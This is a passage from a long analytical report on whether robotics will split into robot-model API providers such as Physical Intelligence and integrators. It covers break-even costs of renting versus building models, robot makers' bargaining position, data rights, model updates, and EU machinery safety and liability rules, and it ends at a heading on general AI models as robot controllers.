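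Holson thinks people can do robotics without a doctorate. He has worked with many undergraduate interns who could do it, and he considers it about as hard as making video games. If he is right, both sides can be partly correct, because the integrator's engineers will have to become roboticists who can diagnose failures and design tests, but not machine-learning researchers. Integrators already employ people who install grippers and debug production lines, so they are better placed to learn these skills than the jam factory is.

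They will also have to be responsible for the result. Customers would rather pay for a definite outcome than for access to a model, according to the 钛媒体 article. If a provider supplies only logs and test scores, and takes no part in acceptance tests or compensation, its responsibility can't be written into the contract. The jam factory would probably ask for a limit on dropped jars over several weeks of normal production. Unless PI agrees to share the risk of exceeding that limit, the integrator has to guarantee the performance of a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

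## Whether the industry will split into model providers and integrators

An integrator that has to guarantee a rented model's performance might prefer to own the model. According to the newsletter, most companies will still do better to rent (premise 3), so making models and deploying robots will become separate businesses (premise 4).

### How a project divides today

In conventional automation, the robot maker sells the arm, its controller and the software for programming it. The integrator designs the installation and buys or builds the gripper, fixtures, conveyors and guards. It also writes the program and tests the whole system until the customer accepts it. The customer runs the line and often has to call the integrator back when the product changes.

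The robot arm usually accounts for a minority of the cost of a complete system. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, put worldwide robot sales at about $13 billion in 2016. It estimated that complete systems, including software, peripheral equipment and engineering, were worth about $40 billion, so robots made up roughly a third of what customers spent. The estimate is rough and ten years old, and the share varies from job to job.

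Mike Xia is chief executive of Anvil Robotics, which sells robot arms and developer kits. He told Sacra that a factory may pay an integrator $500,000 to $1 million to fit a system to one part of a production line. If a third of a $750,000 project were spent on robots, $500,000 would be left for everything else.

### What an API takes over

| Task | Conventional project | With a model API |
|---|---|---|
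| Arm and controller | Robot maker | Robot maker |
| Gripper, cameras and fixtures | Integrator | Integrator |
| Software that finds objects and plans movements | Integrator | Provider's model, which the integrator fine-tunes |
| Computers for training and running a model | Usually none | Provider |
| Demonstrations of the job | None | Integrator or customer |
| Connection to conveyors and warehouse software | Integrator | Integrator |
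| Safety and acceptance tests | Integrator and customer | Integrator and customer |

The provider takes over a good deal of difficult software, but most of the work is still done on site, and the integrator also has to record demonstrations. Suppose programming makes up $150,000 of a $750,000 project and an API halves that cost. The customer saves $75,000, or 10% of the total, before paying for the API.

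An API is therefore unlikely to make ordinary automation much cheaper. It matters more for jobs that factories would otherwise leave to people. Xia describes workers in Asian factories who plug in parts, pack boxes and stick on labels. The position of the box and the way the bag opens vary, so people have done this work more efficiently than conventionally programmed machines.

### The companies in between

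Xia sees the industry dividing into three groups. Model companies such as PI and Generalist supply the "brain", hardware companies such as Anvil supply the body, and solutions companies combine the two for a particular market. A solutions company that automates a warehouse has to connect the robots to the warehouse's computer systems and learn which goods move through the warehouse and how many people and stations are involved. It also collects data on site and owns the customer relationship. Xia had not expected this group, but most of Anvil's customers belong to it.

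Xia's interviewer objected that a sufficiently general model would leave room for only one company. Xia replied that a handful of general language models already support many application companies in fields such as accounting and customer support. He thinks the same will happen in robotics, because somebody has to take a model that works 80% of the time and get it to 99.99% for a particular customer.

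Xia sells to these companies, so he has an interest in their success. His sales figures suggest most of them are at an early stage. Only 15% to 20% of Anvil's customers have bought again, and companies that collect training data are the biggest source of repeat business. Startups come back for five or ten more robots, and Xia hasn't seen a startup with hundreds. Anvil was only a year old at the time, so the low rate of repeat orders is not surprising.

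PI's early partners don't quite match the newsletter's description of integrators either. Weave, Ultra and Almond get their models from PI but build their own robots, so they do much of the robot maker's work as well as the integrator's. If conventional integrators stay reluctant to deploy these models, as ABI Research found, startups like these may take the work instead. Model providers would still be separate companies, but the other tasks would not each have their own.

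### Renting a model or building one

Suppose a company has to choose between an API and a model of its own, on these assumptions:

- A model team costs $3 million a year. That would cover six people at $500,000 each, including salaries, training runs and test robots. Xia found that even companies that had raised about $150 million had only five or six people working on this kind of robotics.
- The API costs $3 an hour, the lowest price that Dream Labs lists.
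- The company's own computing costs $1 an hour for each robot. At Modal's summer price of $3.95 an hour for an H100 chip, four robots would have to share each chip.
- Each robot works 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days.
- The two models are equally good.

The company saves $2 for every hour that a robot runs on its own model, so it needs 1.5 million robot-hours a year to recover the $3 million. That takes 375 robots. The general formula is:

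break-even hours = team cost / (API price − own computing cost)

A company with ten robots would pay $120,000 a year for the API, or $3.04 million to do the work itself. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even hours a year | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 million | 375 |
| Team costs $1 million | 0.5 million | 125 |
| Team costs $10 million | 5 million | 1,250 |
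| API costs $10 an hour | 0.33 million | 83 |
| API costs $1.50 an hour | 6 million | 1,500 |
| API costs 75 cents an hour | Never | Never |
| Own computing costs $2 an hour | 3 million | 750 |
| Robots work 2,000 hours a year | 1.5 million | 750 |

The result is most sensitive when the API price is close to the cost of the company's own computing. At the 75 cents an hour that Koetsier reported, the company could never save money by building its own model, because running it alone would cost more than using the API.

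PI's price could be above or below these figures. Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* puts it at about $300 per robot per month, or 90 cents an hour for a robot that works 4,000 hours a year. However, Sacra's longer profile of Physical Intelligence notes that the beta announcement doesn't establish a standard price per robot, so it isn't safe to base a decision on the $300 figure.

The weakest assumption is that the two models are equally good, and small differences in quality can matter more than the API fee. Suppose the rented model succeeds 99% of the time and the company's own model 98%, and a worker who costs $25 an hour needs one minute to fix each failure. At 150 items an hour, the rented model prevents 1.5 failures an hour and saves about 63 cents. At 1,200 items an hour, the speed of Dexmal's parcel robots, it prevents 12 failures and saves $5 an hour, so the company should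 rent the model regardless of how many robots it has.

The same arithmetic can favour building a model. A company that knows one job extremely well might train a model that beats the rented one by a percentage point. On the fast line, it would then save $7 an hour, including $2 in API fees, and would break even with 107 robots.

It would be hard for six people to train a better model than Physical Intelligence's from scratch, but they could fine-tune π0, which is downloadable. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of data was enough to fine-tune it for a variety of tasks. If three people could do the fine-tuning for $1.5 million a year, the break-even point would fall to 188 robots.

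Premise 3 therefore looks sound for nearly all of today's customers, who have far fewer robots than that, but it is weaker for customers who succeed. Ultra wrote in Physical Intelligence's February post that it was scaling towards hundreds of deployments, which could bring it close to the point where building its own model would be cheaper. PI could respond with a discount. A company with 1,000 robots would spend $7 million a year on its own model, or $1.75 per robot-hour, so PI could keep that customer by charging slightly less, though it would earn much less per hour.

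Developing their own model may make sense for companies that expect to build very large fleets. If matching the best rented model cost $100 million a year, a company would need 12,500 robots to break even at the same prices. An integrator has no realistic chance of reaching that number, but a humanoid maker that hopes to produce tens of thousands of robots plausibly could.

### When industries split

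Even if renting a model is cheap, the split may not work technically. The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark studied a similar change in the computer industry in *Design Rules* (2000). Before the 1960s, the parts of a computer were so closely connected that a new model often needed new peripherals and new software. For its System/360, released in 1964, IBM decided in advance how the parts would connect. If a team followed these rules, it could design its own part, or module, without consulting the others. Soon other companies were selling disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's machines.

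Modules also let more people experiment. Baldwin and Clark compare this to holding options, because a buyer can look at several versions of a module and keep the best. If quality varies randomly along a bell curve, the best of two attempts will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. If ten companies each try a different way of packing jars with the same rented model, the best will probably do better than the one team a vertically integrated company assigns to the job.

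Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor explain in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) why industries don't always split this way. While a product isn't good enough for its customers, companies compete on performance, and they improve it most by tuning all the parts together. A standard interface prevents some of that tuning. Once the product is good enough, customers care more about price, convenience and choice, and companies that specialise in one part gain the advantage.

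They add that a company can buy a part from an outside supplier only if both sides know which properties of the part matter, can measure those properties, and can predict how the part will affect the rest of the system.

### Images in, actions out

Robot models already have an interface in a narrow sense, because a program can check whether the input images and output action chunks have the right format.

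The API is not yet an industry standard. Dream-1 returns positions for the grippers, while other models return commands for the joints. Switching providers would be much harder than exchanging disk drives on a System/360, because an integrator would have to change its software and probably fine-tune and test the new model from the beginning.

The integrator also can't tell much from the format about whether the jars will reach the box. Success rate matters most, and measuring it can take hundreds of attempts. The result applies only to that robot, job and model version, so Christensen and Raynor's second condition can be met only through repeated testing.

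Prediction is the hardest condition to meet. If an engineer moves a camera or fits a softer gripper, nobody can calculate how many more jars the robot will drop. Karol Hausman, PI's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task* that even PI can't really predict how good a model will be until it has finished training and testing it. When PI released its models openly, people used them for driving, surgical robots and agriculture, a wider range than he had expected. This variety is a good sign for the market, but PI's failure to foresee it means that the provider can't give customers a reliable list of what the model will do.

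Fine-tuning makes up for some of this. An integrator that buys its model and robot separately can record demonstrations with its own gripper and use the API to train the model on them, so it doesn't have to predict how the gripper will affect the model. But Weave's gains from pretraining, which API customers can't repeat, suggest that closer cooperation between model providers and integrators still helps, at least for folding laundry.

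Hausman himself thinks an earlier set of interfaces in robotics failed. For years, roboticists divided a robot's software into perception, planning and control. The perception software passed on an object's position, the planner worked out a path, and the controller followed it. Researchers later improved the results by training each part with machine learning, but Hausman thinks the approach broke down at the fixed interfaces between the parts. A person who picks up a glass doesn't first write down its coordinates. PI therefore trains one model to go directly from images to actions.

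PI's API removes those internal boundaries but keeps the one between the model and the robot's body. Supporters of vertical integration can apply Hausman's argument to this boundary too. If engineers were wrong about how to divide seeing from moving, they may also be wrong about how to divide the model from the body.

Touch sensing may be the first serious test of this. Xia says a complete camera costs about $12, while a sensor that measures force and twisting traditionally costs a couple of thousand dollars and is difficult to install. He thinks this is largely why today's most popular models rely on cameras, and he expects force sensing to help raise robots' success rates from between 80% and 95% to 99.99%. A vertically integrated company could add the sensor and train its model to use it in the same project. If the jam-factory integrator bought the same sensor, it would get little benefit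 until its provider's model accepted force readings.

Christensen and Raynor's theory predicts that demanding jobs will stay with integrated companies for now, because robots aren't good enough at them yet. The split should come first in jobs where a moderate success rate is already useful, such as packing orders at 150 items an hour with help from remote workers. The jobs PI's partners have chosen fit this prediction well.

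### The case for building both

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, is the clearest example of the opposite strategy. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to develop models for its robots, and a year later it ended it to build its own models. Brett Adcock, its chief executive, argued that Figure could not outsource its AI, just as it could not outsource its hardware.

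Figure's model, Helix, runs on computers inside the robot. According to Sacra, Figure also makes its own batteries and actuators, the motors that move the joints. It can tune Helix for its own hands and battery, and for jobs such as handling parts at BMW. If Helix performs a certain grip poorly, Figure can change the hand, while PI has to work with whatever hand the customer bought.

A humanoid has more to gain than an arm on a bench when one company makes both the robot and its model. It has to keep its balance and run on a battery, so it needs a model that suits its onboard computers. Every robot in the fleet has the same joints and cameras, so data from one is directly useful to the rest. When something breaks, the customer has one company to call, which avoids arguments over whether the model, the gripper or the network was at fault.

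Data is another reason to stay integrated. Gashero, a senior robotics engineer in China, told 钛媒体 that a robot company's recordings, failures and working procedures are often its main assets. If PI trained on the data a company uploaded, that company would help improve a model that also served its competitors. He expects the strongest companies, which have the most valuable data, to be the least willing to hand it over. PI could reduce this concern by clearly promising not to train on customers' data, but it would then lose one of the main benefits of having customers.

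Tesla also develops its Optimus robot and the model that controls it, and the humanoid maker 1X does the same with NEO. Sacra's profile of Physical Intelligence puts Apptronik in this group, although Apptronik has worked with Google DeepMind on AI for its humanoids since December 2024. Agility Robotics is also a partial exception. It builds its warehouse robot, Digit, and the software that manages the fleet, but Digit relies on conventional planning for a narrow range of jobs.

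Price may be the integrated companies' best argument. Sacra estimates that Figure charges about $1,000 a month for each robot, or $12,000 a year. An API at $3 an hour would also cost $12,000 a year for a robot that works 4,000 hours, and the customer would still have to buy the robot. If Sacra's estimate is right, either Figure is charging very little to win customers or $3 an hour is too much for a model alone.

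None of this shows that integrated robots work better. No public test has compared Figure's robot with one using a rented model on the same job. Most of the technical advantages of integration also apply mainly to humanoids, while much of the work Xia expects robots to take over happens at a table or bench, where he sees no use for legs.

Any advantage that integrated companies have may be temporary. Jiabin (家斌), an entrepreneur in Singapore, told 钛媒体 that they benefit largely from a shortage of good parts and models. For example, he said only a few companies in the world make a certain kind of three-fingered hand, but more than ten may do so next year. If good hands, motors and models all become easy to buy, he expects integrated robot companies to lose value, as PC makers did when specialists took over the components.

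### Why PI doesn't build robots

PI's founders also think that one part of the robot, its intelligence, is far from good enough, but they draw the opposite conclusion to Figure's. Hausman told Sequoia Capital that intelligence has always been the bottleneck in robotics. More than a decade ago, robots could clean a house if a person controlled them remotely, so the hardware was already capable of the work but lacked a substitute for the person. Better hands raise the limit of what a robot could do, but robots with simple grippers still don't perform as well as a human operator using the same grippers.

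A company that builds a robot for one application has to spend much of its time on hardware, the product and customers. Hausman thinks it therefore makes less progress on the bottleneck than a company that works only on that. A model company can also learn from many kinds of robots and environments, which is the only way he knows to make models work in new situations.

This fits Christensen and Raynor's theory. They recommend integration around whatever isn't good enough. If that is the model, the same company should record the data, train the model and test it, as PI does. PI can leave the arm to another company if it is already good enough.

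People's success in operating robots by remote control is good evidence that robot bodies are adequate for many jobs, though not all. A person steering a robot is often slow, so completing a task this way doesn't show that the robot could do it at a speed worth paying for. A lifetime of experience with touch also helps people guess from the picture alone how hard the gripper is squeezing, so a model may need a sensor where a person can manage without one. Hausman's argument is therefore strongest for jobs such as folding laundry and packing soft items, and weaker for screwing lids onto jars.

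Chen Xiangyu, the former member of a robotics startup's founding team, compared PI with Momenta in his interview with 钛媒体. Momenta supplies driving systems to several carmakers and builds no cars. Tesla builds both its cars and their driving systems, so the car industry supports both arrangements. But a carmaker can spread the cost of fitting Momenta's system over many nearly identical cars, whereas the jam-factory integrator may have to fit PI's model to a single robot.

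### What happened to Covariant

Covariant sold a shared model for other companies' robots before PI did. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded Covariant in 2017 to train one AI system across many robot arms, most of which picked items in warehouses. Its customers usually bought the software as part of a complete picking system, through partners such as the robot maker ABB and the warehouse company KNAPP.

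When Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, first predicted that robotics would divide into horizontal layers, he presented Covariant as the leader of the change. By the time he visited Physical Intelligence (PI) in 2024, he had concluded that Covariant and the similar companies Ambi and Dexterity had been too early to profit from the idea. He warned that companies of PI's generation could end up the same way if, after five years, their only products were for research and manufacturing.

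In August 2024 Amazon hired about a quarter of Covariant's staff and three of its founders, including Peter Chen, the chief executive. Amazon also bought a non-exclusive licence to use Covariant's models. Covariant could therefore keep serving other customers under new leadership, but it had lost much of the team that made it a leading model company.

The deal casts doubt on premise 4, because the people behind a shared model went to work for a company that deploys robots on a very large scale. It also makes sense given the costs of renting and building a model. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of its robots carry shelves and don't need a model like Covariant's, but even if only a small fraction did, Amazon would be far past the break-even point for building its own.

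PI's outcome could differ from Covariant's. Covariant's models came before most of the recent progress in language and vision models, and the company depended heavily on warehouse picking. Outside developers couldn't simply upload data from a different kind of robot and train a model themselves. PI's wider range of customers should make it less dependent on any one of them, although a large customer could still try to hire its researchers.

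### Whether providers will stay out of deployment

Skild AI is the best evidence that a company can now earn substantial revenue from robot models without making robots. It earned about $30 million in less than six months of 2025, according to Tutova, and its annual run rate passed $100 million in September 2026.

Skild's revenue of $100 million a year probably comes from more than access to a model, perhaps including development work or complete installations. A provider that charges $3 an hour earns $12,000 a year from a robot that works 4,000 hours, so it would need about 8,300 such robots to earn that much. Skild had hundreds of robots in factories in August. Even if it had 1,000 by September and all its revenue came from them, it would be earning $100,000 a year from each. Skild therefore supports the idea of a model company that works with many kinds of robot, but is weaker evidence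 that model-making and deployment are separating.

By the same arithmetic, PI has a reason to move into deployment. To earn $1 billion a year at $3 per robot per hour, it would need more than 83,000 robots working two shifts. An integrator may charge $750,000 for a single project. Instead of charging by the hour, PI could charge for each jar packed, or deploy robots itself and keep more of what the customer pays.

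Deploying robots itself would also give PI data. Hausman told Sequoia Capital that PI had already begun to do this in a commercial setting, and that he expects deployed robots to become the largest source of training data. He said the cost of collecting data becomes negative when a robot does paid work, because the customer pays for the robot's time. PI can get similar data through the API only if its customers agree to share it.

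Physical Intelligence (PI) thinks that a field such as surgery or construction needs an entire company. If PI took on a dozen such fields, it would need a dozen teams who understand the work, and it would compete with the customers it had invited to use its API. It is more likely to choose a few very large jobs, such as packing orders in warehouses, where one solution can run at hundreds of sites. A jam factory with a single packing line would probably still need an integrator.

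## What robot makers gain and what they give up

According to the newsletter, a market of model providers and integrators changes the position of companies that build robots. An API lets these companies use a capable model without paying to develop one, but their competitors can rent the same model.

### Selling a robot without a model team

Robot.com, a San Francisco company formerly called Kiwibot, has more than 500 robots in use, most of which deliver food and parcels on campuses. In June 2026 it launched R-noid, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base that does jobs such as packing orders and folding linen. The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* reports that about a dozen customers already had just under 40 R-noids. One of the robots loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

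Other companies supply much of R-noid's intelligence. According to *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), a single model, PI's π0.7, controls the arms for packing, picking and folding. FieldAI provides the software for moving safely around a building and coordinating several robots. Formic helps customers try out the robots and put them to work.

Robot.com's product page, *Humanoid labor, working now*, lists packing tortillas into cases from a turntable among its robots' tasks. Few niches that small could bring in enough revenue to fund their own model. A model team costing $3 million a year would cost Robot.com $75,000 for each of its 40 robots. An API at $3 an hour would cost $12,000 per robot for 4,000 hours of use a year.

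A rented model also helps with what Dream Labs calls robotics' chicken-and-egg problem. People won't buy a robot until it is useful, but its maker needs data from robots in use to make it useful. Carmakers avoided this because a car with no self-driving ability is still worth buying, and its driver generates data. A new robot with a model trained on other robots can do some work from the start, and remote staff can help with the rest.

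R-noid still needs a lot of human help. Robot.com expects about 70% autonomy in early deployments. If that figure is a share of working time, a person would have to assist each robot for almost two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Deployment takes 8 to 12 weeks, and some tasks need 50 hours of recorded data first.

Robot.com has also been developing custom models with PI since 2025, well before the API opened, and later got early access to the API. R-noid is therefore good evidence that a company can sell a robot without a large model team, but weaker evidence that it could do so through an API alone.

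Robot.com's chief executive, Felipe Chavez, told Business Insider that the company had already built what it needs to operate, maintain and remotely control robots, along with a help desk and systems for handling data. This is mostly experience in running a service. It is unclear how much of R-noid's body Robot.com designed itself, because its partners include Astribot, a Shenzhen robot maker that has raised more than $100 million, according to Humanoid.Guide. If Robot.com buys most of the body as well as the model, another company with good customer service could do the same.

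### When buyers compare robots on price

If two robot arms run the same model and pack jars equally well, a jam factory has little reason to pay more for one of them. This holds only if the model works about as well on both arms, the factory can switch between them without much new data recording and testing, and both are strong and precise enough for the job.

Transferring skills between robots lets Robot.com start with a capable model, but the better skills transfer, the more easily a customer can replace R-noid with a cheaper robot. Dream Labs already shows its model controlling two-armed robots from competing manufacturers, including Trossen and ARX.

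The need for new demonstrations does little to keep a robot maker's customers from switching to a cheaper robot. If an operator costs $25 an hour, 50 hours of recording costs $1,250 in wages. A customer would pay that to save $10,000 on a robot, though testing the new robot and fitting it to the line would add to the cost.

Hardware prices are falling. Dream Labs says a capable pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000, and it counts seven two-armed wheeled robots priced under $15,000, a range that barely existed a year ago. At $3 an hour, the model would cost more than the $2,000 arms after 667 hours. Dream Labs stands to gain from cheap robots, since each one could use its API. It expects the first buyers to be consumers and small teams, because a business won't buy a robot unless it is cheaper, faster or more reliable than a person.

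An industrial robot might cost $40,000 and work for 12,000 hours, or two shifts a day for three years. Its body would then cost about $3.33 an hour. A model fee of $3 an hour would nearly equal that and add up to $36,000 over the robot's life. The table compares this robot with cheaper ones and leaves out electricity, repairs and human help.

| Robot price | Working life | Body, per hour | Body and model, per hour |
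|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 12,000 hours | $3.33 | $6.33 |
| $30,000 | 12,000 hours | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| $15,000 | 12,000 hours | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| $15,000 | 4,000 hours | $3.75 | $6.75 |

If a robot maker cuts its price by a quarter, from $40,000 to $30,000, the customer's combined cost for the robot and the model falls by 13%. If the model provider halves its fee instead, the combined cost falls by 24%.

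The provider may also earn more from each robot than the company that built it. Suppose the $40,000 robot costs $28,000 to make, so its maker keeps $12,000. If the provider spends $1 an hour on computing, it keeps $24,000 over the same 12,000 hours, before paying for its research. If competition then pushes the robot's price down to $34,000, the maker keeps only $6,000 and has to sell twice as many robots to earn as much as before.

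A model that can do more jobs increases the demand for robot arms. Premise 5 is therefore right that robot makers' position will change, but some could end up with a larger business overall even if they make less profit on each robot.

Price also matters less while robots need so much help. If remote staff cost $25 an hour and a robot needs them 30% of the time, the help costs $7.50 for every hour the robot works, which is more than the hourly cost of the $40,000 body and the model combined. Increasing autonomy from 70% to 90% would save $5 an hour, whereas getting the robot for free would save only $3.33. Until competing robots need about the same amount of help, a sensible buyer will care more about autonomy than about the robot's price.

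### What still sets a robot apart

Durability can outweigh a large difference in price. In the table, the $15,000 robot that wears out after 4,000 hours costs more per hour than the $40,000 one, and the customer has to install and test a replacement twice in three years.

The robot's body also affects how often the model succeeds. A loose joint or a camera that shifts in its mount can make a good model miss. If a $25-an-hour worker needs a minute to fix each failure, raising the success rate from 98% to 99% saves $7,500 in labor over 12,000 hours of operation at 150 items an hour. At 1,200 items an hour it saves $60,000, so the customer should choose the better-made robot even if it costs twice as much.

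Some limits come from the robot's hardware rather than the model. R-noid can lift 4 kilograms with each arm. A case of twelve 700-gram jars weighs 8.4 kilograms, which is too much for both arms together. R-noid's battery lasts three hours, so the robot has to recharge or stay plugged in during a full shift.

Hands are a better opportunity for robot makers. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) lists them among the field's lasting limitations, because mechanical hands are still far less dexterous than human ones. But as with touch sensors, a better hand is worth little until a model can use it, so its maker would have to persuade PI or one of PI's competitors to support it, or train its own model.

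Service matters most when something breaks. If a stopped line costs the jam factory $500 an hour, waiting two eight-hour shifts for a part costs $8,000. That is most of what the factory saved by buying the $30,000 robot. An established manufacturer with technicians nearby therefore has an advantage over a startup that ships cheap arms from another continent.

A robot maker can help its customers collect good data by fitting every robot with the same cameras in the same positions. If its contracts allow the maker and its model provider to use customers' recordings to develop models, the maker could sell its robot with a tested model for a task such as packing jars. A cheaper competitor would have to develop its own from scratch.

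### Who may train on the recordings

The launch posts by PI and Dream Labs are announcements, not contracts, so a robot maker has to check the agreement it signs to find out who owns its recordings and whether the provider may train on them. A company can own its recordings and still have agreed to that training.

A provider might use a customer's 50 hours of tortilla-packing recordings only to fine-tune that customer's model, or its engineers might also watch the failures to find faults in the service. If the provider also trains its next general model on the recordings, the customer will have paid for data that also helps competitors with cheaper robot arms.

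A right to have the recordings deleted gives robot makers only limited protection, because deleting the videos doesn't remove their influence on a model already trained on them. To be sure of removing that influence, the provider usually has to retrain the model without them.

The robot maker may not be free to grant PI these permissions, since it first needs an agreement with the factory shown in the videos.

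Sharing data can still be worthwhile for a small company. Weave's and Ultra's robots improved after PI added their data to its pretraining. A robot maker could ask for a lower fee in return, or for a year's delay before the provider uses the recordings in a model that competitors can rent.

### Taking a trained model elsewhere

Most of what a fine-tuned model has learned still comes from the provider's training, so PI has a reason not to give customers a copy. A contract could name the customer as the owner of a fine-tuned model but allow the model to run only on PI's servers.

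A robot maker that keeps its original recordings can fine-tune another provider's model on them. If the recordings include joint angles and gripper positions, they will work both for Dream-1 and for models that output joint commands. The robot maker should also keep its corrections, failure records and test results, which would be much harder to replace than the model.

The computing needed to switch to a new model is cheap. At $760 each, the estimate for one of Physical Intelligence's experiments with π0.5, ten training runs would cost $7,600. Testing the new model on every job would probably cost more.

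A company can find out how dependent it is on its model provider by fine-tuning a competing model once or twice a year on the same recordings it used for its current one. If the competing model does nearly as well, the company can negotiate over price. If it does much worse, the company at least knows that it depends heavily on its provider.

### When the provider changes or withdraws a model

Physical Intelligence plans to keep updating the models behind its API. This could greatly benefit robot makers, because robots they have already sold can improve without new parts. Ultra reported in Physical Intelligence's February post that its throughput and reliability rose with each new model generation.

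A new model that is better on average can still be worse at one job. Robot.com offers 19 tasks. To notice a drop in success rate from 99% to 98%, it would need about 2,300 attempts at each task, or 43,700 in total, even if it already had the results for the old model. At 150 attempts an hour, one robot would need 291 hours, or 18 days of two shifts each. Ten robots would need less than two days. A large fleet is therefore an advantage when models change often.

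The robot maker needs the right to keep using the old model while it tests a new one, and to return to the old model if the new one does badly. It can then move a few robots to the new model first. If the provider replaced the model for everyone at the same time, a fault could stop every customer's robots at once.

Old models will not stay available forever. From π0 to π0.7, PI released a new model about every six months. At that rate, six more would appear during the three-year life of the $40,000 robot. If PI supported each model for only a year, the robot maker would have to retrain and retest at least twice.

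A provider can also close or, like Covariant, lose its researchers to a larger company. A robot maker shouldn't promise its customers three years of service if its own contract lets the provider leave after three months. It could ask for a year's notice and for permission to run the last model on its own computers if the service ends. It could also keep a slower model of its own as a backup.

### Who has to make the robot safe

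The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on machine safety on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Most of its duties fall on the "manufacturer", which under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) includes anyone who builds a machine to sell under their own name or for their own use.

A robot arm by itself usually counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't do a particular job without a gripper and other equipment. Its maker has to meet the safety requirements that apply to the arm, declare that it has done so, and supply assembly instructions. The jam-factory integrator who turns the arm into a packing cell becomes the cell's manufacturer. The integrator then has to assess the risks, remove or reduce them, document the design, declare that the cell complies, and attach the CE mark.

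R-noid is closer to a complete machine, so Robot.com would probably have these duties itself if it supplied the robot in the EU. It could not avoid them by having the customer install the model, because a machine that lacks only the software for a job its manufacturer foresaw still counts as complete.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, divides the work in a similar way. Its 2025 revision has one part for robots and another for robot applications and cells. An integrator that follows the standard has to consider the whole installation, because an arm slow and gentle enough to work beside people can still injure someone if it holds a knife. The standard is voluntary, but under the EU Regulation a machine that follows a standard on the EU's official list is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

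### How a remotely updated model fits the rules

A hosted model falls under a general requirement that no remote device connected to a machine may cause a hazardous situation. The integrator must therefore design the cell to stay safe whatever PI's servers send back. A lost connection must not create a hazard either.

If the cell meets that standard, replacing the model mainly affects how well the cell packs jars. The integrator's job would be much harder if it relied on the model to detect people. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that need an outside assessment, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. National authorities may also ask for the program logic in a machine's technical file if they need it to check safety, and an integrator can't provide the internal workings of a model it rents.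 The integrator has to keep that file for at least ten years, and PI may have withdrawn the model by then.

The European Union requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy to stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Whether these rules cover a model whose parameters stay fixed between updates is debatable, so an integrator would be wise to limit the arm's movements as if they did. The EU also requires the machine to log new versions of its safety software and keep each record for five years after the upload.

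An update can also make somebody else the manufacturer if it is a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the jam factory retrains its robot to cut open sacks with a knife, and now needs a new barrier wired into the safety controls, the factory would probably become the manufacturer of the modified cell. A new version of PI's model that only packs jars more neatly would not change who the manufacturer is. If PI changes a hosted model without warning and the new version creates a hazard, it is less clear who made the modification. The integrator can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning for updates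 in its original design and approving each one before its robots use it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

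The new requirements probably won't apply to most robot models. According to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the requirements cover AI with a safety role, in kinds of machine for which the law already provides for outside assessment. They don't cover AI that only automates a job, and the government expects them to apply to few current machines. But AI can have a safety role just because its failure could endanger someone, which is another reason to keep the robot's protections separate from the model.

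The existing duties still apply before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before the new standards appear, and should take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

Neither the law nor the standards fully settle how to show that a robot is still safe after its model changes. Ando sees this as a gap in current standards and proposes a fixed format for the model's outputs. Each movement command would include the model's version, limits on speed and force, and an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds. The robot would reject commands that had expired or exceeded a limit, and engineers could later check which version had produced each command.

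### Who answers for an injury

These safety rules determine who must make a machine safe, which is not quite the same as who pays when it hurts someone. If the packing robot breaks a worker's wrist, the integrator would have a weak defense even if PI's model chose the movement, because the integrator was supposed to expect bad movements and build a cell that could stop them. The arm's maker could be responsible if the brake failed, and the factory could be responsible if somebody had removed a guard.

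PI might share the responsibility. A 2024 EU directive on compensation for defective products covers software as well as physical goods, so an injured person may have a claim against the supplier of a defective model. The integrator and PI can also agree in their contract who covers which losses, though this doesn't normally take away the injured person's rights.

Any of these claims would need evidence. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the amendment leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028, because standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

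A hosted model makes the problem worse because part of the evidence is on another company's computers. The integrator can keep its own record of what the robot sent and received, and of the model's version. At two requests a second, each with three 50-kilobyte images, these records take up about 1.1 gigabytes an hour, or 4.3 terabytes a year for a robot that works two shifts. Storing them costs little compared with a dispute over an injury.

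Robot makers could build these records into their products, along with tested limits on force, speed and reach that no model can override. An integrator responsible for somebody else's model would have good reason to pay more for such an arm, even if a cheaper one packed jars just as well.

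## Competition from general AI models, open weights and large platforms

The jam factory's integrator could use another company's model, as the newsletter predicts, without PI or Generalist earning anything. It might rent a general model from OpenAI, download a robot model for free, or get one from Nvidia along with the robot's computer. It might also have a general model write an ordinary program for the robot, in which case it wouldn't need a robot model.

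### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

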